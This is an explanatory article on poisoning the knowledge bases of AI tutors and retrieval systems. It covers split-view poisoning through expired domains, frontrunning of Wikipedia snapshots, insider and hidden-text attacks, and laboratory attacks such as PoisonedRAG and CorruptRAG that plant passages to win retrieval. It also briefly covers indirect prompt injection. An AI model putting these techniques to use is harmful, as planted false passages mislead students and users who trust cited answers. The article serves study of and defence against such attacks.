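# Poisoning of the knowledge bases behind AI tutors and retrieval systems, and the provenance controls against it

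## How tutoring and retrieval systems use a knowledge base, and what poisoning means

An AI tutor is a program that answers students' questions in ordinary language. It runs on a large language model, a system that writes text by predicting which words come next. Many tutors also search a *knowledge base*, a stored collection of documents such as textbooks, lecture slides or encyclopedia articles, and the model writes its answer from what the search returns. Engineers call this method *retrieval-augmented generation*, or RAG. Company assistants and government help services also use it.

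*Knowledge-base poisoning* means deliberately adding or altering documents in the collection of documents that a system searches, so that the system gives the answers an attacker wants. The attacker does not need to change the language model or see students' questions. Write access to one of the collection's sources may be enough, and if a source is an open wiki, almost anyone has that access. In a related attack, *training-data poisoning*, the attacker puts text where a developer will gather it to train a model, which alters the model itself.

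### From a document to an answer

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method's name and the basic design that course tutors still follow. *From Surface Learning to Deep Understanding* (Ostrowska, Kukla and colleagues, 2026) describes one such tutor, a plug-in for the online course platform Moodle. The plug-in processes a textbook chapter in a few steps.

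A teacher uploads the chapter as a PDF, Word or PowerPoint file. At *ingestion*, software extracts the plain text and cuts it into *passages*, the short pieces that the system stores, searches and retrieves. The system's designers choose how long passages are. Ostrowska and colleagues got the best results with 512 characters for science and engineering and 1,000 for the humanities, where a point of interpretation takes more text to explain. Lewis and colleagues cut a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each.

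Another model then turns each passage into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents the text, so that texts of similar meaning lie close together. A database keeps the numbers alongside the words. When a student asks something, the system converts the question into numbers too, and a component called the *retriever* scores passages by how close they lie to it:

score(q, d) = sim(η(q), η(d))

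In the notation of *RAGShield* (Patil, 2026), q is the question, d a passage, η the embedding function and sim a measure of similarity. Lewis and colleagues used the inner product, which multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products. With millions of passages, an index finds the top scorers approximately, without scoring every passage. The retriever returns the k passages that score highest. In the Moodle tutor, k is 10. When the developers tried 15, the search found no more of what the answers needed, and the extra passages distracted the model.

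A high score means that a passage is about the same thing as the question. The calculation doesn't take accuracy into account, so a sentence that gives the wrong year for an event can score as high for a question about that event as one that gives the right year.

Next comes generation. Software puts the question and the retrieved passages into one prompt, and the language model writes from them. One of the two original versions worked passage by passage and then combined the results:

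p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z), summed over the k retrieved passages z

The probability of answer y to question x is a weighted sum of the answer's probabilities given each retrieved passage, with weights assigned by the retriever. Each passage that supports an answer adds to that answer's probability. The model also draws on what it learned in training. On a standard set of search-engine questions, Lewis and colleagues' system correctly answered 11.8% of those for which no retrieved passage contained the correct answer.

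The last step is the citation. Students who use the Moodle tutor can open the page number and text fragment behind an answer to check whether the tutor reported its source correctly, but this doesn't show whether the source itself is correct. The same limit applies to *faithfulness*, a measure of how closely an answer keeps to the retrieved text. The tutor scored 0.97 on this measure with science and engineering material, but a tutor that repeated a false passage accurately would also score well.

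### An invented example: the town mill

In a fictional example, a school runs a local-history tutor whose knowledge base holds one textbook, and the retriever returns two passages per question (k = 2). A student asks when the town mill opened. Three passages from the textbook match the question most closely.

| Textbook passage | Score | Retrieved |
|---|---|---|
| Chapter on the mill, which gives the opening year as 1846 | 0.82 | Yes |
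| Life of the mill's founder, which repeats the year | 0.76 | Yes |
| Chapter on the river, which mentions the mill without a date | 0.70 | No |

The tutor answers "1846" and cites the page. Both retrieved passages agree, and they have almost equal weight. If the weights are proportional to the exponential of the score, as in the system of Lewis and colleagues, the first passage gets 51.5% and the second 48.5%. Getting into the top two therefore matters far more than ranking first. A new passage from any source needs a score above 0.76 to get in, and it then replaces the founder's biography.

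### The same document as training text

Lewis and colleagues tested how far answers follow the collection. They asked their system who held each of 82 political offices that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018, using a Wikipedia copy from each date without retraining the system in between. With the matching copy, it named the right person 70% of the time for 2016 and 68% for 2018. It named the 2016 office-holder in only 12% of cases with the 2018 copy, and the 2018 office-holder in 4% with the 2016 copy. The researchers considered it an advantage that people can read and edit the collection directly. An attacker could also edit it to change the answers, although neither copy in this test was poisoned.

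Documents also reach a tutor more slowly, through the training of its language model. A developer who gathers web text for training may pick up the same chapter, or a wiki page that quotes it. Each text slightly shifts the model's *weights*, the numbers that determine its output. Unlike the knowledge base, the weights can't be used to identify the page behind an answer. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) describes knowledge in weights as expensive to update and hard to trace to its origin. A tutor with a clean knowledge base may therefore still run on a model that learned from a poisoned page.

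An operator who finds a false document in the knowledge base deletes it, along with its passages and embeddings, so the retriever can no longer return them. The operator also has to find every copy and make sure the next import does not bring the document back, but each deletion takes effect with the next question.

For a trained model the corresponding operation is *machine unlearning*. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue for a strict definition. Let D be the training data and F the part to forget. Unlearning succeeds if the updated model Θ′ is indistinguishable from a model Θ_R that developers train from scratch on D without F. Because training involves chance, the comparison runs between probability distributions over models:

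exact: L(Θ′) = L(Θ_R); approximate: Dist(L(Θ′), L(Θ_R)) ≤ τ

Dist is a measure of distance and τ is the tolerance. The exact form can rarely be achieved for large models. Many products advertised as "forgetting" something only train the model to refuse a question or give a different answer. Yoon and colleagues point to studies in which a paraphrased question or a little further training brought back the supposedly forgotten material. They add that even a properly retrained model may repeat a statement if copies of it remain elsewhere in the data.

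Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested eight approximate unlearning algorithms on poisoned image classifiers and language models. They gave the algorithms the complete list of poisoned samples, which is more than a real defender would usually have. No algorithm undid every type of attack, and which ones helped depended on the task. One attack in the language experiments used a trigger word to make a model misjudge the sentiment of a text. This is quite different from planting a false fact, such as the wrong opening year for a mill, so the result applies to false facts only by analogy.

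Retraining without the poison removes its influence, but this is often prohibitively expensive and requires finding the poison first. *Potion* (2024) reports that, for image models, undiscovered poison left in the data reintroduces the attack even after full retraining. *Delta-Influence* (2024) describes a method that traced bad behaviour to the responsible training samples from as little as one affected test example, and retraining without those samples removed several attacks. A developer can therefore clean a trained model in principle by finding the poison and paying for a new training run, whereas a school can clean its tutor by deleting a file.

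### What counts as poisoning

Poisoning has three conditions. Someone must want a system to give particular answers (intent). That person must place or alter text in a collection that the system retrieves from or that developers train its model on (route). The answers must then move in the desired direction (effect), so text that the retriever never returns is a failed attempt. The text need not be false. The target can be a single known question or a whole topic. Of the 64 attack papers in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 31 describe attacks on the broader kind of target, and in most of those the attacker does not know how future questions will be worded. A few of the 31 describe attacks that steer the stance of answers on a contested topic.

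Suppose the printer of the mill textbook set 1864 instead of 1846. The wrong year would reach the student by the same route as an attack and be just as misleading, but it is an honest error because nobody intended it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, also excludes failures without an adversary, such as inaccuracy. Lewis and colleagues warned that Wikipedia, or any other outside source, will probably never be entirely factual. Defenders face a different problem with misprints than with attacks, because nobody has worded a misprint to score well in retrieval or will reword it once a filter catches it.

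A retracted paper can do damage even when nobody meant harm. Suppose a librarian uploads a genuine article, the journal retracts it a year later, and the copy stays in the knowledge base. A check of origin and integrity would pass the copy, because its source is real and the file has not changed, so the knowledge base needs a separate check for retractions. If the author invented the data, that is fraud against readers and reviewers, but it is not in itself poisoning. It becomes poisoning when someone who knows of the retraction uploads the paper, or keeps it in place, in order to steer the tutor.

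Vandals falsify a page deliberately, but they may not be targeting an AI system. A teenager might change the mill's date on a wiki as a joke for human readers. If the school's tutor copies the wiki that afternoon, the false date still enters its knowledge base. Under a strict definition, this is poisoning only if the vandal meant an AI system to repeat the date, and the operator who finds the edit will seldom know that. Controls therefore have to be based on how false content enters and what effect it has, which an operator can inspect, and treat both kinds of vandal alike.

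Satire also lacks the intent that poisoning requires, and the fault lies mostly in ingestion. A humorous article about the mill may carry a clear label at the top of the page. When software splits the page into passages, the label ends up in one passage and the joke in another. The retriever may then return only the joke, without the label that identified it as satire.

Sourced advocacy edits, which researchers have studied on Wikipedia, are the hardest case for the definition. An editor adds true, properly referenced sentences that all favour one side of a dispute. The definition does not require falsehood, so these edits count as poisoning if the editor makes them to change what AI systems answer. They are ordinary, though partisan, editing if the editor is writing for human readers and follows the wiki's rules. The text may be identical in both cases. A filter that looks for false statements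 will catch neither, and a rule strict enough to exclude both would also exclude much legitimate writing.

Hidden instructions work by a different mechanism, *indirect prompt injection*, in which a document contains a command to the language model, such as to ignore the other passages, and the model follows it as if it came from the operator. Vassilev and colleagues list data poisoning and indirect prompt injection as separate attacks. Xu and colleagues also separate them, but they classify a command planted in the stored collection as knowledge poisoning because the collection is where the attacker first acts. This classification fits the three conditions. A command in a stored document is knowledge-base poisoning that works through injection, while a command on a web page that an assistant reads live and never stores is only injection. The distinction matters for defence because a system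 trained to ignore commands in its passages will still treat a plainly stated false date as true.

### Who can write to a knowledge base

Most research on attacks assumes this kind of write access. Of the 64 attack papers that Xu and colleagues classified, 42 begin by planting content before retrieval. Only 4 of the 56 defence papers focus mainly on that stage, by checking what enters the collection or tracing bad answers back to stored documents. The survey covers only some of the eligible papers, so these proportions may not hold for all of them, but the imbalance is large enough that a different selection would be unlikely to reverse it.

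Patil classifies attackers by the credentials they can show. The classification is useful, although the experiments behind it are small. Patil was the sole author and used 500 passages, 63 attack documents and simulated signatures.

**A member of the public** can edit a wiki, publish a web page or submit a public comment, then wait for a collection to import the text. They can word it to resemble a likely question, which is not difficult when the syllabus is public. The public cannot write directly to a collection like the Moodle tutor's, which takes only what teachers supply, but a teacher may add such text by uploading a handout downloaded from the web. In the mill example, an outsider can add a competing passage but cannot change the three in the textbook. If the school had built its tutor on a wiki, the outsider could also change the original wording, and the next import would bring the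 changes into the collection.

**Someone who forges a trusted source** copies a ministry's letterhead, registers a web address that resembles a museum's, or attaches a made-up digital signature. This works against busy staff and software that checks only the name on a document, but not against software that verifies signatures, because a valid signature requires the real source's private key. Forgery is much easier when the real source doesn't sign its documents, as is common with school materials.

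**An insider** has valid access: a teacher, an administrator, or an outsider who has taken over one of their accounts. The insider's documents pass every check of origin because the origin is genuine. Unlike the first two attackers, an insider can also alter or remove documents already in the collection. Changing one digit in the 0.82 passage would leave it about as close to the student's question as before, and the tutor would give the wrong year and cite the textbook for it. Patil identifies such replacement in place as the limit of any control that inspects documents only on arrival. An insider cannot easily avoid leaving traces if the system records a *hash* of each file (a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes) and keeps its *audit trail*, the log of who added or changed what, out of the insider's reach. These records may identify the person afterwards, but they do not prevent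 the first wrong answer.

**Someone who exploits the software that reads files** relies on programs extracting text that people can't see. A PDF can contain a hidden layer of text, a web page can use styling to make words invisible, and some characters have no width. A teacher opens such a handout, finds nothing wrong and uploads it, and ingestion stores the hidden sentences along with the visible ones. The teacher's approval is genuine, and any signature on the file is too, because it covers the hidden text as well. This attacker needs somebody with access to accept the file. The attack fails if the software removes invisible text before splitting the document into passages, or shows the reviewer the extracted text instead of the page as displayed.

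## Measurements of wikis, snapshots, mirrors and expired domains

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, asked whether an outsider with little money and no inside knowledge could get the write access that most research on attacks assumes. They studied collections for training models, but a tutor that draws on a list of web addresses or a copy of Wikipedia takes in text by the same routes. They bought lapsed web domains, logged who requested files from them, and analysed the public record of Wikipedia edits, without releasing any poisoned material. Such measurements can show that a route is open and what it costs, but not that anyone has used it or that a system's answers would change as a result.

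### Expired domains and split-view poisoning

Maintainers of large collections of captioned images often publish only a web address and a caption for each image, because storing and distributing billions of images would cost too much and raise copyright and privacy problems. Users download the images from their original sites. LAION-5B, one of the largest of these collections, lists about five billion images.

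The list of addresses stays the same after publication, but whoever owns a site can change what its addresses return. In *split-view poisoning*, the maintainer sees a harmless image at an address, but later users download a different one. The attacker doesn't have to break into anything, because anyone can buy a domain name after its owner stops paying for it.

Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in ten image collections in May 2022 and again in August, each time from two data centres. They counted a domain as expired if all four lookups failed, and as buyable if a registrar also offered it for sale. At July 2023 prices, 60 dollars a year or less would have bought control over at least 0.01% of the images in each collection. Earlier laboratory attacks on image models had succeeded by poisoning about that share of the images.

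Older collections generally contain more expired domains, and people still download them, as the researchers' figures for five of the ten show.

| Collection | Released | Images on expired domains | Downloads per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 6.48% | at least 15 |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 1.04% | at least 29 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.71% | at least 10 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 1.51% | at least 5 |
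| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 0.29% | at least 7 |

New datasets also contain links to expired domains. The researchers checked COYO-700M on its release day, 30 August 2022, and found that someone could buy expired domains hosting 0.1% of its images for less than $1,000. Its makers had spent nearly a year gathering the images, and some site owners had let their domains lapse during that time.

To count downloads, the team bought six expired domains for each collection, the three that hosted the most images and three at random. From August 2022 their server logged every request for twelve months, about 15 million a month, and answered every image request with a "not found" error. Web crawlers and ordinary visitors also send requests to old domains, so the researchers counted a download only if one internet address requested at least 90% of the listed images on the purchased domains, including one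 from each of the six, and at least half of its requests there were for listed images. They counted more than 800 downloads over six months that an attacker could have poisoned. The true number may be higher, because the rule excludes downloads spread over several internet addresses.

The researchers tested the effect of swapped images only on a local copy of LAION-400M. They replaced 1,000 images per target, choosing images on domains that an attacker could have bought for a total of 1,000 dollars, and trained an image model on the altered data. The model gave the wrong label that the researchers wanted for 60% of the target images. In a second test, a safety filter flagged 90% of the harmless target images as unsafe. These are large effects from a tiny part of the data, but both tests concern image classification, so they are weak evidence of whether a tutor would repeat a false date.

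Carlini and colleagues checked whether anyone had already done this by looking for domains that had changed hands and begun to return different images. Among the CC-3M domains with more than ten images, they found one, and its new owner was only showing advertisements. An exact comparison of the files turned up two more, but in both cases the original owner still had the domain and had re-encoded the images. In LAION-400M, they found that 183 million images had changed by August 2022, too many to inspect. They sampled a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most changes, and found nothing malicious.

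The CC-3M search would probably have exposed an attacker who had bought a domain with more than ten images. The LAION-400M search was weaker because the researchers no longer had the original files and could only compare embeddings, and a carefully altered image might have almost the same embedding as the original. Harmless changes are also very common. Of CC-3M's 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million of those were identical to the originals, so an attacker's replacement would be one of nearly two million changed files.

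Reviewers for the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, which accepted the paper, objected that the attack works only where standard integrity checks are missing. The researchers agreed, but replied that every large dataset of the past decade lacked these checks, including three that appeared after the first version of their paper. Their reply was reasonable, since a missing check is still a weakness when nearly everyone omits it. Six of the collections have since added image hashes, which let a downloader reject any image that has changed.

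A school can create the same weakness on a small scale. Suppose the school in the mill example approves a list of web pages, which its software fetches again each term, and one page belongs to a small museum that has since closed. Whoever buys the museum's lapsed domain can publish a new history of the mill at an approved address. They would have more freedom than the attacker in Carlini and colleagues' study, who could replace images but not captions. Nobody seems to have counted how many tutors rely on lists that include expired domains.

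### Wikipedia snapshots and frontrunning poisoning

Volunteers and automated tools often revert vandalism on Wikipedia within minutes. Wikipedia forbids crawlers from copying its live pages in bulk, so developers who want the whole encyclopedia download a *dump*, the official snapshot. English Wikipedia supplied more than 75% of the words that trained BERT, an influential early language model, and 1.5% of the Pile, a later and much broader collection.

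In *frontrunning poisoning*, an attacker makes a bad edit shortly before the snapshot program copies the article. Even if an editor reverts the edit ten minutes later, it stays in the snapshot permanently, and every model or knowledge base built from that snapshot starts with the false version.

A predictable snapshot schedule helps attackers. Under the old snapshot process, an attacker who didn't know the timing would have had to keep a bad edit in place for up to about three weeks to be sure it was copied, and few bad edits would last that long. An attacker who knew roughly when the program would reach an article needed the edit to survive for only an hour or so. In 2022, copying English Wikipedia began on the 1st and the 20th of each month and took nearly a day. The programs went through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, and Wikimedia published their progress. From these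 public records, Carlini and colleagues could usually predict when an article would be copied to within about 30 minutes.

They then measured how fast editors react, using all edits to English Wikipedia from January 2021 to June 2022 and identifying reverts by the wording of editors' comments. About 32% of the reverts came more than an hour after the previous edit.

The estimate that an attacker could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia combines the forecast with these reaction times. For any article the attacker can fail in two ways. An edit that comes too late misses the snapshot, while one that comes too early gives editors time to remove it. In simplified form:

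share of articles = average over all articles of (chance that nobody reverts the edit before copying) × (1 if the edit came in time, 0 if it did not)

The researchers knew only the interval in which an article was copied, so they counted an edit as successful only if it was made before the interval began and survived until it ended. Because of this strict test, the average was 6.5% even with the best timing they could find, far below 32%. The figure is therefore also a cautious estimate of the chance that one edit to an average article would reach the snapshot.

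The calculation favours the attacker by ignoring account blocks and limits on the rate of editing, and by using the best timing, chosen with hindsight. Other assumptions work against the attacker. The calculation allows only one attempt per article, and it assumes that each revert undid the edit immediately before it, which makes bad edits look shorter-lived than they sometimes are. The researchers made no test edits because they considered that unethical, and they did not expect anyone to reach 6.5% in practice. But someone who wants a local-history tutor to give the wrong year for the mill needs only one article, and can try again before the next snapshot.

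Smaller Wikipedias were often more exposed. Of the 35 other language editions analysed, 22 were easier to poison than the English one. The estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. A small wiki takes less time to copy and changes less between snapshots, so the forecast is more accurate. These figures are rougher than the English one because none of the researchers actively contributed to any Wikipedia, and they had to infer each community's words for a revert from samples. The greater exposure still matters for schools that teach in other languages, because multilingual training collections rely more heavily on Wikipedia than English ones do.

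Limits on editing speed assume an attacker with ordinary accounts. The Signpost's *Single-page Edition* (2026), an issue of Wikipedia's volunteer-written newspaper, describes an accident involving much more powerful ones. On 5 March 2026, during a security review, an employee of the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia, accidentally loaded an old malicious script. Accounts with advanced permissions began to post the same Russian message across Meta-Wiki, where volunteers coordinate their projects. Administrators blocked editing on all Wikimedia sites for about an hour and cleaned up. The Foundation had no reason to suspect an outside attacker, and the message was obvious vandalism, but many pages changed at once without anyone editing them by hand.

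The 6.5% figure covers only whether a bad edit gets into the snapshot, not the steps between a stored article and a tutor's answer.

### How Wikimedia makes its snapshots in 2026

Wikimedia has partly replaced the process that Carlini and colleagues measured. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026), a task on Wikimedia's public tracker, records a decision of 12 January to publish a new kind of export beside the old files and to stop the mid-month run. A reply to The Anome's *SQL metadata files problem*, a bot operator's complaint about missing files, confirmed that files previously released on the 1st and the 20th now come out only on the 1st.

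The new exports also work differently. Software writes them from a large internal table of page content, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML*. Under an early plan for the system, Wikimedia Phabricator's *Dumps 2.0 Phase I*, a continuous stream of page changes would feed such a table, and the files would appear with a delay of at most two days. Another Phabricator plan was to update the table hourly.

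The weakness probably remains, though in a different form. The old system still produces an important file containing the current text of the articles, and a developer wrote during the January discussion that there was no plan to remove it. If the old system still copies articles in sequence, the 2022 analysis applies to that file, but an attacker has one opportunity a month instead of two. The new exports don't depend on a program copying the live articles one by one, so the old forecasting method may not work on them. But the date is still public, and if every article came from the table as it stood at a single moment, an attacker would have less to forecast than before. Neither the decision nor the plans mention a random copying order or a waiting period for review. Carlini and colleagues had suggested both remedies when they reported the vulnerability to Wikimedia, whose researchers acknowledged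 it at the time.

With fewer snapshots, a bad edit that gets into a monthly file also stays in the newest official version for a month, whereas previously the next run might have replaced it after two or three weeks.

The exports do not always appear on schedule. Wikimedia Phabricator (2025) records a complaint that a weekly export from Wikidata, Wikimedia's database of structured facts, was missing in early October 2025, and that this had happened several times in the preceding months. Such delays would make an attacker's forecast less accurate, but they are not a deliberate defence. No published study seems to have repeated the 2022 measurement on the new exports, so the current figure could be higher or lower than 6.5%.

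### How long bad edits last

The largest recent count of reverts comes from a Wikimedia engineer's work on a data-processing problem. In *spike_T426469_revert_window.md*, xcollazo (2026) used the complete edit history of all Wikimedia's wikis up to March 2026 to sort 467 million reverted edits by how long they lasted before being reverted.

| Time until the revert | Share of reverted edits |
|---|---|
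| Up to 48 hours | 55.1% |
| 2 to 7 days | 6.6% |
| 7 to 30 days | 8.4% |
| 30 to 90 days | 6.9% |
| 90 days to 1 year | 9.5% |
| More than 1 year | 13.4% |

This looks much worse than Carlini and colleagues' estimate that editors of English Wikipedia catch 90% of such edits within a day, but the two counts measure different things. Carlini and colleagues looked at one closely watched wiki and assumed that a revert undid only the edit just before it. The engineer included every wiki and counted an edit as reverted whenever a later one restored an earlier version of the page exactly, regardless of the reason or how many edits lay in between.

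Many of those reverts have nothing to do with vandalism. Bots, programs that do routine maintenance, often undo each other's work when circumstances change. *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia* (2018) found a median of 62 days between a bot's edit to an article and another bot's revert. On English Wikipedia, that median rose from 26 days in 2008 to 299 days in 2016. These slow reverts are mostly routine maintenance, and they inflate the long delays in the engineer's table by an unknown amount.

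The engineer also found that 35% of reverted edits were still on the page at the start of the next month, when Wikimedia now takes its snapshot. This figure is not the share of vandalism that gets into the files, because it covers all reverted edits. The thirty wikis with the highest shares are all Wiktionaries, Wikimedia's dictionaries, mostly in smaller languages, and on each of them at least 96% of reverted edits lasted into another month. Ordinary vandalism is unlikely to produce this pattern, and bot maintenance is a more plausible explanation.

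Even so, when nobody times edits to coincide with a snapshot, slow reverts matter more than fast ones. False text that stays up for an hour at a random time has about a 1 in 720 chance of being copied by a monthly snapshot, while false text that stays up for a year gets into about twelve snapshots. A knowledge base that imports Wikipedia every month will therefore pick up mostly errors that editors have overlooked for a long time. A careful attacker could try to plant an error of that kind instead of timing an edit to the snapshot.

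Revert counts are least informative about hoaxes and deliberate false facts. A *hoax*, an invented person or event written to look genuine, is counted only after somebody removes it, so surviving hoaxes are left out. The engineer's method also misses a false date that an editor corrects by rewriting the paragraph, because the rewrite doesn't restore an earlier version exactly. The underlying records are in some doubt too, since Wikimedia Phabricator's *Document edit history shift* warns that the stored history is not entirely fixed and that hardly anyone has investigated how it changes. None of these counts gives a survival time for hoaxes or deliberate false facts.

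### Mirrors, forks and circular citation

Copies of a wiki article made before editors correct an error still contain it. Wikimedia Foundation's *Wikimedia Downloads* makes copies easy to find by linking to a list of mirrors for old dump files and to Kiwix files, which hold a whole wiki for offline reading. A school with a poor internet connection can use the same Kiwix file for years. The file is well protected against new vandalism because outsiders cannot edit it, but it also gets no corrections until someone replaces it.

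Developers can also get ready-made copies from sites that share data for machine learning. Wikimedia Enterprise, the Foundation's commercial service, updated its English and French collection on one such site, Kaggle, in May 2026. It says it refreshes its copy on Hugging Face, a similar site, only when it publishes a new version, and it offers monthly snapshots and a live stream of changes to users who need newer text. Developers who choose such a copy for convenience may not consider its date.

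Old Wikipedia snapshots remain in circulation after Wikimedia has removed them. The Foundation deletes its dumps after about six months, according to the description of *Wikipedia XML revision history data dumps (stub-meta-history.xml.gz) from 20 April 2017*, a set of Wikimedia files that researchers uploaded elsewhere so that others could repeat their work. Those files record who edited what and when, without the article text, but anyone may republish full articles in the same way, and nobody can then recall the old versions.

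A user who downloads from a mirror can use published hashes to check that the file is complete. *testwikidatawiki dump progress on 20240501* (2024), a mirrored status page for a test wiki, lists the hashes of the files and the time each step of the dump finished. A poisoned snapshot would pass this check, because the bad edit was already in the file when Wikimedia calculated the hash. People may also miss more obvious signs of trouble. In September 2025, one version of the English Wikipedia dump was about 75 gigabytes, three times its normal size. A volunteer on Wikimedia Phabricator, who had shared earlier dumps through a file-sharing network, guessed that 99% of users wouldn't notice.

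The same Wikipedia sentence can enter training data through several of these copies. The Signpost (2025) notes that developers take Wikipedia text either from the official dumps or, perhaps more often, as part of larger collections such as Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. A developer who replaces an outdated dump may still have the old wording in the crawled pages, where it looks like text from an unrelated website.

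Unlike a mirror, which is supposed to match the original, a *fork* is a copy that a different group edits independently, so the volunteers who patrol the original have no control over it. *Knowledge manipulation on Russia's Wikipedia fork; Marxist critique of Wikidata license* (Smallbones, E mln e and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on Ruwiki, a fork of the Russian Wikipedia. A fork is dangerous for a retrieval system because most of its articles may be identical to the originals, so a spot check can miss the articles on contested subjects that differ.

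Web archives raise a similar problem, because an archive's owner can change an old page as easily as the owner of a live one can, and readers have less reason to suspect it. Wikipedia editors often link to an archived copy in case the cited page disappears, and readers take that copy as proof of what the page once contained. In February 2026 the editors of English Wikipedia decided to stop using one such archive, archive.today, and to remove all links to it. The Signpost reports that they did so mainly because the site had used its visitors' computers to attack a blog, but the article's headline also mentions altered content.

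*Circular citation* can make a copied error look like a well-sourced fact. Suppose someone changes the opening year of the town mill on a wiki from 1846 to 1864 without giving a source. A local newspaper then repeats the wiki's year in an anniversary article. Later, a careful editor notices that the sentence on the wiki has no reference, finds the newspaper article and cites it. The wiki now appears to have an independent source, although the newspaper's only source was the wiki. If another editor removes the year, someone else may restore it in good faith and point to the reference. A tutor that searches both the wiki and the newspaper would find two passages that agree, and with k = 2 they could be the only passages it retrieves.

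A control that requires a second source would accept the false year, and an origin check would correctly confirm that the newspaper published the article. To find the error, someone has to compare dates and see that the year appeared in the wiki before it appeared in the newspaper. The wiki's full edit history shows when the year was added, but a snapshot of the current articles doesn't include that history.

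Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens, or how far a false statement spreads through copies after the original wiki removes it. A researcher could sample reverted false edits and search for them a year later in old dumps, mirrors, forks and crawled pages. Until someone does that, an operator who learns of a correction on Wikipedia can't estimate how many of the tutor's other sources still contain the error, and has to search them one by one.

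## Laboratory experiments on retrieval

A false sentence in a snapshot can harm a student only if the retriever returns it and the language model repeats it. Researchers study these two steps on their own systems by loading a public collection of documents, adding false passages and asking the questions that the passages target. They usually measure the *attack success rate*, the share of targeted questions for which the system gives the attacker's answer. In nearly all of these experiments the false passage is in the collection from the start, so the rate measures what happens after an attacker has added the passage, not how likely the attacker is to succeed in adding it.

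### Two conditions for a false passage

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *PoisonedRAG*, set out two conditions that later attacks also build on. Under the *retrieval condition*, the false passage must be among the k passages that the retriever returns for the targeted question. Under the *generation condition*, the language model must give the attacker's answer when it reads that passage:

retrieval: p ∈ Top-k(q, D ∪ P)

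generation: LLM(q, p) = r

D is the clean collection, P is the set of planted passages, p is one of them, q is the question and r is the answer the attacker wants. The generation condition applies to p alone. Zou and colleagues assumed that a passage that misleads the model by itself will probably still do so alongside other passages. This assumption holds less well when some of the other passages contain the right answer.

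The two conditions can conflict. A passage that only repeats the question matches it as closely as possible but contains no answer, while a persuasive false account may use different words from the question and rank too low. The PoisonedRAG attack therefore joins two pieces of text, one that resembles the question and one that carries the false claim. The attacker doesn't need to see the collection or use the language model. With PaLM 2, the researchers' default model, attacks that used knowledge of the retriever's inner workings had the same or slightly lower success rates than those that didn't.

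In the mill example, suppose someone plants two passages that give the opening year as 1864. Both describe the opening in much the same words a student would use.

| Passage | Score | Retrieved |
|---|---|---|
| Planted passage, which gives 1864 | 0.88 | Yes |
| Another planted passage, which gives 1864 | 0.85 | Yes |
| Textbook chapter on the mill, which gives 1846 | 0.82 | No |
| Textbook life of the founder, which gives 1846 | 0.76 | No |
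| Textbook chapter on the river, without a date | 0.70 | No |

With the same weighting as before, the planted passages get 50.7% and 49.3%, the model never reads the textbook, and the tutor answers "1864". The textbook's hash still matches, and the faithfulness score and citation would look normal.

Zou and colleagues also tried attacks that meet only one condition. They used *Natural Questions*, a set of real search-engine questions with answers in Wikipedia, and had the system retrieve five passages per question. Passages that only repeated the question filled all five places, but their success rate was 3%. Text designed to steer the model without regard to retrieval was never retrieved, and its success rate was 2%.

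Plain false text without the piece that resembles the question did much better. On Natural Questions, it filled about half the places and succeeded for 69% of questions. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia article, it filled 99% of the places and succeeded every time. A language model had written these texts to answer the targeted questions, so they were all on topic, but the result suggests that a hoax or a vandal's paragraph can mislead a retrieval system without any special wording.

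### From five planted passages to one

In the main experiment, Zou and colleagues planted five passages for each of 100 questions per dataset. The Natural Questions collection held 2.7 million clean passages, HotpotQA 5.2 million, and MS-MARCO, which comes from web pages, 8.8 million. With PaLM 2, the attack succeeded for 97% of the questions on Natural Questions, 99% on HotpotQA and 91% on MS-MARCO. Across eight language models, success rates ranged from 88% to 99%. Before the attack, the PaLM 2 system had answered 70% to 83% of the questions correctly.

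The size of the collection hardly matters, because a planted passage competes only with the few clean passages closest to the question. The attackers planted five passages among millions and the system retrieved five. On Natural Questions, 96% of the retrieved passages were planted, so the model usually had nothing true to read. The experiment is therefore a good measure of how easily an attacker can fill the available places, but it gives little information about how a model chooses between a false passage and a true one.

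An attack that plants one passage per question tests that choice, because it leaves at least four of the five places for other texts. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) designed such an attack, CorruptRAG, in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. The attacker must know the correct answer as well as the question, because the planted passage describes the correct answer as outdated. One version uses a fixed template, and in the other a language model rewrites the template as ordinary prose. The researchers tested both versions with four GPT models on 100 questions from each of the same three datasets, and the success rates ranged from 84% to 98%.

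In the mill example, a single planted passage with a score of 0.88 would be retrieved along with the textbook's chapter on the mill. The model would then have one source for 1864 and one for 1846, with almost equal weight. The planted passage could also explain the disagreement by claiming that older books give the wrong year. The textbook would contain no rebuttal, because its author never knew of the false claim.

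In tests by Zhang and colleagues, PoisonedRAG succeeded for 52% to 69% of the Natural Questions targets with only one passage per question, although they write that it works only when its passages outnumber the correct ones. This may be partly because correct passages are scarce in this dataset. In a check of 50 questions without any attack, most had fewer than three relevant passages among the top five.

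Other researchers have since built single-document attacks with more elaborate stories. *One Shot Dominance* (2025) describes one that also works on complex questions about how several things are related. For *ToxicRAG*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model write a short account of how experts came to abandon the accepted answer, with invented discoveries and endorsements from institutions. With four small language models, they report success rates of 86% to 91% on Natural Questions, 74% to 80% on HotpotQA and 61% to 63% on MS-MARCO.

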